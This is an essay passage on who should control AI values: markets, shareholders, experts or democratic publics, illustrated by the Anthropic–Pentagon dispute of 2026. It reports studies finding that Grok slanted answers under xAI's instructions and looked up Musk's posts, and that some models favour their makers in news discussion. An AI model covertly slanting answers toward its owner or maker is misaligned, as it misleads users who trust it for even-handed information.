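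The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that, by 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant, though the answers that moved left suggest that xAI did not fully control the result.

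An owner's views can also influence a system without an explicit instruction. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. According to its log, Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". The system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk, and xAI says the model no longer does so, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok cited Musk on some questions but not on most.

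Musk's preferences don't explain every peculiarity of xAI's products. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They used a classifier to score how conservative each biography's writer seemed. The score rose with the politician's own conservatism on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia, so liberals looked further left there and conservatives further right. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 showed no significant extra shift to the right (a difference of 0.016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072). Only 27 politicians were in that group, so the study could have missed a small effect.

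Companies also have reputations to protect. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. They scored each company's models on a scale from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (complete favouritism towards their maker). xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no evidence of favouritism in the models of Google, Meta or Alibaba, which have just as much reason to want it, so commercial motives don't make this bias inevitable. They could not tell whether the other four companies intended the bias, caused it by accident or had models that developed it by themselves. At each of the four, the newest model was the least biased. But the bias takes a large statistical comparison to detect, so users can hardly notice it and switch to another company's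 model.

### Exit, voice and shareholders

A defender of markets can accept much of this evidence. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a public decision gives everybody the same answer, which perhaps 50.1 per cent of them want and only for a while, whereas markets and voluntary associations let people decide differently. He also values firms as a check on state power. McGarry sees disagreement about objectives as a reason to decide separately, whereas Kasy sees it as a reason to decide together. OpenAI faced the same disagreement when it withdrew its flattering model, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that a single default cannot suit 500 million weekly users. If some people want a blunt chatbot and others a gentle one, a vote would needlessly disappoint one group.

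McGarry's argument is much weaker for a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects, because the applicant did not choose the software and is not a customer who could stop buying it. McGarry accepts that some questions need a single public answer, so he and Kasy disagree mostly about how many questions do.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit can damage a firm's profits quickly, but its managers learn little from it about what is wrong. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go. If the users most worried about safety abandon a careless AI developer, the users who remain are the ones who mind least. Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public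 harm. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society shaped by the state schools, and someone who deletes a social media account still lives under the government that its other users help to elect.

Shareholders can vote as well as sell their shares, and they may care about more than money. Milton Friedman argued that companies should make as much profit as they legally can and leave good works to their shareholders. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm a company does as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Shareholders often can't, so Hart and Zingales want companies to follow what shareholders value overall, including their concern for others, and to let them vote on policy.

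Their proposal could change the choice between designs A and B. Moving from A to B costs the shareholders a total of 3 and gives users and outsiders a total of 5. Someone who owns a millionth of the firm loses three millionths by choosing B, so almost any concern for other people is enough for them to choose it. Someone who owns half loses 1.5, and everyone else, including the other shareholders, gains 3.5. That owner will choose B only if they value a dollar for others at more than about 43 cents for themselves. Shareholder democracy is therefore more promising in a company with many small owners than in one that its founder controls.

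Small owners are also vulnerable to a buyer who intends to return to design A. The buyer can offer more for the shares, and each small owner has reason to accept, knowing that one sale will not decide the outcome. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Even where shareholders resist it, they vote in proportion to their holdings, and the outsiders who lose 3 under design A depend on those voters to care about them.

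## Whether democratic control would do better: arguments from results and from legitimacy

Shareholders who vote on a company's policy might not care about the outsiders it harms. Under democratic control, those outsiders could vote on their own behalf. The case for democratic control rests partly on results and partly on legitimacy, or whether power is held rightfully, so evidence that voters judge badly would weaken only the argument from results.

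### People as judges of their own interests

One argument from results is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Experts may have biases that disadvantage a group, while members of that group are unlikely to vote to disadvantage themselves. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find this argument plausible but incomplete. Its supporters still have to show how serious the experts' biases are and that a vote would avoid them, and to explain elections in which people seem to have voted against their own interests, such as the Brexit referendum. But this last objection assumes that somebody else knows those voters' interests better than they do, which weakens it.

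Voters can make many mistakes and still get what most of them need. Suppose 101 people choose between the old and new versions of a system, and the new one would be better for 60 of them and the old one for 41. Each person votes for the version they think is better for them, but misjudges this one time in five. The new version then gets 60 × 0.8 + 41 × 0.2 = 56.2 votes on average, and if the mistakes are independent, it wins about 92 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a family of results like this, in which a vote can serve the collective interest even though each person votes only for their own.

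A majority's interest can still differ from the group's. If 60 people each gain a dollar from the new version and the other 41 each lose ten dollars, it will usually win a vote, and the group will be $350 worse off.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Large groups may also be good at judging questions that have a right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic theorem about this in 1785. If the members of a group vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each votes for the correct one with the same probability *p* greater than ½, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

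For 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the probability of a correct majority is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. This comes to about 84 per cent. With 1,001 such voters it is about 99.9 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a coin with a slight bias towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that chance will hide the bias. But the same reasoning works against voters who do slightly worse than a fair coin. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

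Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that under Condorcet's jury theorem, 100,000 voters who are each right just 51 per cent of the time would almost never get a decision wrong. They take this as a sign that the theorem's premises are flawed, and mainly blame the assumption that voters' judgments are independent. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists still rely on the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and on the same theories about how to read those figures. If one economist is wrong, the others probably are too.

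The effect of shared errors can be large. Suppose the evidence everyone sees is sound on two-thirds of questions and misleading on the rest. If each voter is right 65 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 35 per cent when it is misleading, each is right 55 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters will be right on nearly all the questions with sound evidence and wrong on nearly all the others. It will therefore be right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if voters' errors were independent. Adding a million voters would not help, because they would see the same evidence.

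A majority that is right 67 per cent of the time is still more reliable than a single voter who is right 55 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a revised theorem in which large groups make mistakes but do better than small ones. Education and discussion matter a great deal in this version, because a group's accuracy is limited by its evidence and its members' ability to use it. AI may become a source of shared error, because if millions of people ask the same few chatbots about a ballot measure, one chatbot's mistake can mislead many voters in the same direction.

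All of this applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus has one, but whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle probably doesn't. Steingrüber and Baum point out that many supporters of democratic control want a vote on AI's values because nobody can be sure that questions about values have right answers, yet they can use the theorem only if those questions do. Majority voting may also produce no stable winner when there are three or more options.

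### Voter ignorance and rule by experts

The theorem supports democratic control only if voters usually do better than chance. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt this in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), arguing that most people know little about policy, vote mainly out of loyalty to a party or social group, and punish governments for events that no government controls. Their best-known example is that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach communities in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tested this in 2018 with many more shark attacks and elections, and found little evidence for such an effect. The shark example may well be wrong, but there is plenty of other evidence that voters know little about policy.

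In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan explains why this ignorance is hard to fix. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends weeks studying AI policy has almost no effect on the result. Brennan thinks people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, and he defends forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

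Condorcet's theorem can also support leaving decisions to experts. If five independent experts are each right 75 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. About 160 independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time would match that. But if the voters share errors as in the example above, their majority is right at most 67 per cent of the time, however many vote.

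But experts share errors too, as economists did in 2007. Specialists in AI often have similar training and work for the companies whose products they would judge. It is also hard to decide who the experts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund objects to epistocracy, or rule by the wise, on these grounds. He grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could reasonably object to being ruled by the rest. Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the wise would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together, even if the rulers were AI systems that escaped the usual complaints about experts.

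The best democratic reply from results is that even unwise voters can remove a government that fails them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press. Voters don't have to understand grain markets to vote out a government that lets people starve, which gives governments a reason to prevent famine. Sen also noted that democratic India avoided famine but still had widespread chronic malnutrition, so elections seem to work best against sudden, visible failures. Voters would probably punish a government that let an AI system cut off people's benefits overnight. Elections would be less reliable against a slow decline in the quality of what people read, and useless against a disaster that could happen only once.

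Brennan's case for knowledgeable voters doesn't support corporate control either. A company's staff may know more than anyone about its models, but they have no special knowledge of what a rejected job applicant needs, and they have a financial reason to ignore it. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, accepts that democracies are slow, open to misinformation and sometimes dismissive of expertise, but maintains that control by corporate boards is worse. She doesn't prove this, and it probably isn't true of every decision. She proposes helping journalists and activists inform the public before officials sign AI contracts. For example, police in several German states use software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData and VeRA, which hide its origin. Better reporting can tell voters about such purchases so that they can judge them.

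### Capture by organised interests

Even well-informed voters can lose to a small group whose members each have more at stake. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a weak rule on AI earns five companies $10 million each and costs 100 million people a dollar each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save a dollar.

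AI has created fortunes large enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley notes that some local political contests in the United States are turning into proxy battles between the OpenAI and Anthropic camps. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that modern democracies were built to combine equal votes with unequal wealth. On this view, a state that fails to restrain economic power is working as designed, so there is no reason to expect it to restrain AI companies.

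This goes too far. Democratic governments have broken up monopolies, and taxes and benefits reduce income inequality in most rich democracies. Even if voters were powerless against owners, that would be no reason to leave AI to the owners, because without a regulator to capture, the companies make the decisions themselves. But capture can be worse than no regulation when the companies gain the use of the state's powers, for example through a licensing law that the largest developers helped write and that keeps out new rivals.

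### Authority and coercion

Arguments from legitimacy usually start from moral disagreement. Reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, and about whether any are, so no developer can convincingly justify its rules by showing that they follow from the correct values. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap". Advocates of democratic control hope to fill it by giving a say in the rules to everyone affected by them.

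On this view, a developer's power needs justifying because it may amount to authority or coercion. Someone with legitimate authority, such as a teacher, can give others a reason to act by telling them to, while someone with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict what others are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing concern with AI. For example, a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed makes its passenger go slower without ordering them to. If anyone is coercing the passenger, it is whoever set the car's rules.

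*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defends applying standards of legitimacy to private firms as well as states, since firms' automated decisions can also determine who gets a job, a loan or medical care. But it doesn't conclude that every firm needs elections. It argues that what makes power legitimate depends on the kind of power and on the drawbacks of the different ways to legitimise it.

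Steingrüber and Baum list four things that democrats must show if they want to use coercion as an argument against leaving AI's values to moral experts:

1. Those who set an AI system's rules can coerce people through them.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Rule by experts cannot prevent it from being illegitimate.

They think each is open to serious doubt. To establish the second, democrats have to assume that coercion is wrong unless someone justifies it, although they began by stressing how uncertain moral claims are. These positions are consistent, because people can be surer of this assumption than of most moral claims. A harder problem is that experts may have a justification for coercion that doesn't require certainty. One candidate is the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to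 be true.

Suppose a shopping assistant's designers think there is a 20 per cent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −100, and an 80 per cent chance that it is harmless and pleasant, with a value of +10. The expected value is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, so the assistant refuses to buy it. The designers have a reason for the refusal, but a customer who is sure that eating meat is fine can still ask why the designers' probabilities should decide what they eat. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can put rival moral views on a single scale.

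Democratic control also has trouble meeting the third condition. Every vote needs rules about who takes part and how to count, and someone may reasonably reject those rules. A vote on those rules would need rules too. Expert rule and markets also rest on rules that somebody might reject, so this is not a particular objection to democracy. Steingrüber and Baum also raise a more practical doubt. When people disagree deeply, what they do agree on may be too little to govern an AI system, and whoever fills in the rest will be imposing values again.

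### Whether a chatbot coerces people who can leave

On Steingrüber and Baum's account, the meat-refusing assistant coerces nobody as long as its user can easily buy meat some other way, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody in a town with other shops. If the assistant became the standard way to shop, so that buying meat without it was very difficult, its rules would become coercive. Experts could therefore prevent coercion without a vote, by making sure that people can always choose between AI systems with different values. A company can make the same defence without claiming any moral expertise, by saying that it owns the product and nobody has to use it.

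This is a good defence for most people with a question, since someone who dislikes how one chatbot discusses abortion can open another within a minute. The defence is weaker if the leading chatbots all refuse the same requests, because then the number of companies makes little difference. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against systems that are "too uniformly aligned" as well as against monopolies. The defence is weaker still for employees whose employer has chosen one assistant for everybody. It fails for people who face a decision made with an AI system they never chose, such as benefits claimants, who cannot take their claims to a different government.

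Democratic control could create coercion. If a majority set one code of values for every chatbot in a country, it would remove the alternatives that had kept any single company's rules from being coercive. The vote might justify that coercion, but letting people choose between chatbots would have avoided it. So the argument from coercion mainly supports voting on rules that people can't escape.

Domination is a broader worry than coercion, because it doesn't require anyone to use their power. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) follow the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who says people live under domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. They apply this definition to social media feeds and search engines, which many people can hardly avoid, and to fraud-detection systems that civil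 servants introduce without a political decision. The definition applies less clearly to a chatbot with good rivals, since being able to leave gives users some power over the company.

They also cite evidence that people value having a say in a procedure. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested an algorithm for dividing goods within a group. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change the result, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman read this as support for the value of being heard, but they admit that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best. The experiment also measured only whether the procedure seemed fair, and a company might get a similar improvement from a consultation it meant to ignore.

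### Himmelreich's objections

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich 2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that AI does not by itself create the kind of power that calls for democratic approval, that participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks participation is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

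The point about resources is strong, because people whom a welfare algorithm has treated badly often have the least time and money for meetings about it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and asking them to help govern AI systems more than to help design them, since unpaid design work may mainly benefit the developer. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, want AI to be democratically legitimate but share the worry about resources, so they propose indirect oversight.

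Himmelreich's critics are partly right about duplication. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that requires AI-generated work to carry a watermark. They correctly say that passing it would not mean the public had decided to let companies replace translators with AI as long as the translations had watermarks. But they also say that the public must make a further decision wherever the law doesn't cover a matter and a system has a dominating influence on people's lives. Legislatures often leave things out deliberately, because they think people should decide for themselves. A gap in the law is more worrying when legislators could not have foreseen the technology.

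Himmelreich's argument is strongest when the injustice is discrimination. If hiring software rejects someone because of her race, she needs an enforceable right and a court that will hear her case. A vote might not help her, especially if the majority benefits from the software. But such rights are part of a constitutional democracy, so this is an argument against relying on participation alone. Himmelreich also wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government. He and Schuster and Kilov are therefore closer to many supporters of democratic control than his paper's title suggests. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, likewise accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, though they think many of the common arguments against it rest on misconceptions.

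### Majorities and the good life

Masley objects to what majorities might do with control over AI. He supports what he calls pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops any group from forcing its way of life on the rest. He contrasts it with "homogenizing" democracy, which looks for the values of the good majority and makes everyone live by them. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim and votes on everything anyone builds there. If the Muslims wanted to buy land for a mosque, they would probably lose the vote.

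He thinks something similar happens when people say nobody wants data centres. By his account, about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, and their wishes count too. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to ban a product because half of people hate it, if a quarter like it and the rest don't care.

Masley also doubts that voting would improve what chatbots say. He cites a poll in which more Americans had a favourable than an unfavourable view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, though he allows that some may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson. He is glad that the main chatbots do not share the favourable view. He expects that a model matched to the median American's views would give uncertain answers about evolution, and says he is "not eager for CreationistGPT". He also does not want to consult the Taliban about chatbots' values, since they can avoid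 the products or build their own. He would prefer communities with different beliefs to have their own powerful models.

Democracies usually handle cases like the mosque by putting some matters beyond a local vote. The US Constitution protects the free exercise of religion, and the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 bars local governments from using land-use rules to substantially burden religious exercise without a compelling reason. Congress passed that statute, so a democratic decision protected a minority from a local majority. A constitution or statute could likewise let a public regulate what AI systems do to other people while forbidding it to prescribe their religious or political opinions. Wielinga and Buijsman, who support democratisation, warn that majority voting alone is unlikely to be enough and want affected minorities to have effective representation.

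Rights are only a partial answer, because courts can be slow or captured and majorities can amend constitutions. Rights also don't settle what a chatbot should say about Jefferson Davis. The public could require a model to follow the historical evidence and leave the answers to historians, but it might not want accurate answers.

Masley's argument about chatbots' opinions also has a weakness. He is content with the current models partly because he agrees with them, and he admits he isn't much bothered that they leave out conservative values he thinks are incorrect. But an owner can change a model's values, as Musk did with Grok, and users who liked the old ones would have no say. Masley's proposal for many models with different values is a better defence because it doesn't depend on the companies agreeing with him, but it requires that those models exist and that people can afford them.

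### Joint and individual decisions

New Global Politics' *democratizing ai* argues that democracy's value lies in a free and equal procedure for deciding "issues of public concern". Much of the disagreement between Masley and the supporters of democratic control is about which issues those are. A useful test is whether different people can have different answers at the same time without burdening or endangering one another. If they can, a vote needlessly overrules the minority, but otherwise somebody will decide for everyone and the only choice is who does.

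A chatbot's tone and its willingness to help with a sermon or a steak dinner easily pass this test, but the risk of a catastrophe does not. If a model can help its users make a pandemic virus, people who have never used it will be in danger, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing another chatbot. Masley agrees that the public has a right to control such risks, which he compares to a neighbour's nuclear weapons. He says the same of AI's potential to concentrate wealth and power, which could leave the powerful with less reason to care what voters want.

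Separate decisions about such risks can go wrong even if everybody is careful. Suppose ten companies each develop a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If release required six of the ten to agree, the chance would fall to about three in a million, though it would be much higher if the companies tended to make the same mistakes.

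This is a reason for a joint decision, but the ten companies could make one by forming a committee without the public. The case for including the public comes from legitimacy, because the companies would be deciding how much danger everyone else must live with. The public can leave technical questions to experts, such as whether a model can help make a virus, on which most voters may do no better than chance. But experts in biology have no special standing to decide how much risk to accept in return for new medicines, because that is a question about values. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining experts and the public in roughly this way, at least for some uses of AI. In one version, the public would identify the considerations that matter and experts would add any it had missed.

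Many decisions fall in between, because people choose separately but their choices affect others, as when people sell their medical records to Kasy's insurer. A data centre serves willing customers but may use its neighbours' water and raise their electricity bills. In such cases the public has a good claim to regulate the effects on others. A town can reasonably limit a data centre's noise and water use, as it would any factory's, but disliking chatbot users is not a good reason to ban the data centre.

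Military use of AI is also a collective matter, but for different reasons. A country has one set of armed forces, which act in the name of all its citizens, and an enemy's retaliation will not spare those who opposed a weapon. The public and its representatives, rather than individual officers or suppliers, should therefore decide whether an AI system may select targets. This does not oblige every company to supply the system. A developer that refuses to sell to the army is deciding about its own work, much as a pacifist engineer does. But if the army cannot get an equivalent system elsewhere, the refusal comes closer to deciding for the whole country.

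## When an elected government overrules an AI company

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. Each side claimed to be protecting democracy. The dispute is a good test of whether government control of AI is democratic control or only state control.

### The dispute over military use

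US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing laws. For example, American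 agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine such records into a profile of every citizen.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they need it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, objecting that the label was "reserved for US adversaries" and that no American company had ever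 received it.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified systems (Kahn, 2026). By 3 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, was amending the deal, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026).

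Anthropic received the formal designation by letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their defence contracts.

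### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon relied on two statutes that give different courts jurisdiction.

| | Section 3252, a law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. |
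| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. | No, it acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026. | The government won on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one. |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against a critic. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

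Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the Washington ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

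The majority is right that the Pentagon depends on whoever trains its models, but that is true of every AI supplier, so the technical risk can't explain why only Anthropic received the label. The courts disagree about whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why it banned contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, which looks much more like punishment.

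The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse therefore expected it to rehear this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

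### Four views of who should have decided

Hegseth held that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Altman largely agreed. He took questions on the social network X that weekend, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that "unelected leaders of private companies" should not have as much power as "our democratically elected government". Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

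The best support for this view is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either restriction. A soldier's life might then depend on the decision of someone nobody elected. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even a fixed policy lets a private company restrict the armed forces.

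This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a poor reason to punish the one that said no. "Any lawful use" also gives the executive more freedom than it seems to, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. Voters can't easily judge those lawyers' decisions about secret surveillance.

Others think a supplier may refuse to sell. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal did not interfere with the country's defence policy. That argument became harder to defend in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it despite the dispute. Congress has provided for some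 hard-to-replace suppliers in the Defense Production Act, but it is unclear whether that law could force a company to retrain a model or give up its terms of use.

It would be better for Congress to set the rules by restricting AI surveillance and specifying when a weapon may select its own targets. "Any lawful use" would then have a clearer meaning. The rules would also outlast the current president and cover every supplier, whereas Anthropic's contract could restrict only Anthropic's product. But a president can veto a bill that limits his own powers, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Waiting for Congress leaves the matter with the executive in the meantime.

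Legislation would not settle everything either. Altman was the executive most willing to defer to elected leaders. Yet even he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

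Another reasonable view is that neither party spoke for the public. Nobody asked Americans about the two uses, and on Ovadya and colleagues' scale both the Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal were at L0. Many people tried to take part through the courts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They could argue about what the law meant, but the judges had no authority to ask what the public wanted. Still, the government was more accountable than Anthropic, because Americans can elect a Congress that repeals the 2018 law but cannot remove Amodei.

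### Mandates, statutes and constitutional limits

Whether an executive's order counts as democratic control depends on where the power behind it came from, and the government's actions against Anthropic differ greatly in this respect. Congress passed the 2018 law and can amend it, and a court reviewed the designation made under it. If the court's majority read the law correctly, the designation is an indirect and rather crude form of democratic control. No statute authorized Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, so that ban was state control rather than democratic control.

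Trump's order to all agencies, which cited no statute, is harder to classify. Anthropic argued that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin rejected that claim because the company had not done enough to prove it, but she did not find that he had the power. She ruled against the agencies that carried out the order on other grounds, including free speech.

When an executive has the power to act, constitutional rights still limit what a majority may do with it. The First Amendment would have barred the government from punishing Anthropic for its public statements even if most Americans had wanted it to. Enforcing that limit supports democracy, although unelected judges would be overruling the majority, because voters need to hear criticism of a government to decide whether to keep it. This matters especially for AI, where many of the people who can tell voters that an official is wrong work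 for companies that want government contracts. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people in the field warned that the government's actions would discourage such debate.

Courts tend to be more cautious when the government cites military necessity. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". That caution is understandable, but judicial limits may be weakest as a result when an executive has most reason to want AI for force or surveillance.

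### The June withdrawal and the secret framework

In June the government turned from its own purchasing to companies' model releases. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos, but Americans lost access as well. The models were available again on 1 July.

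OpenAI then planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The center is a liberal critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

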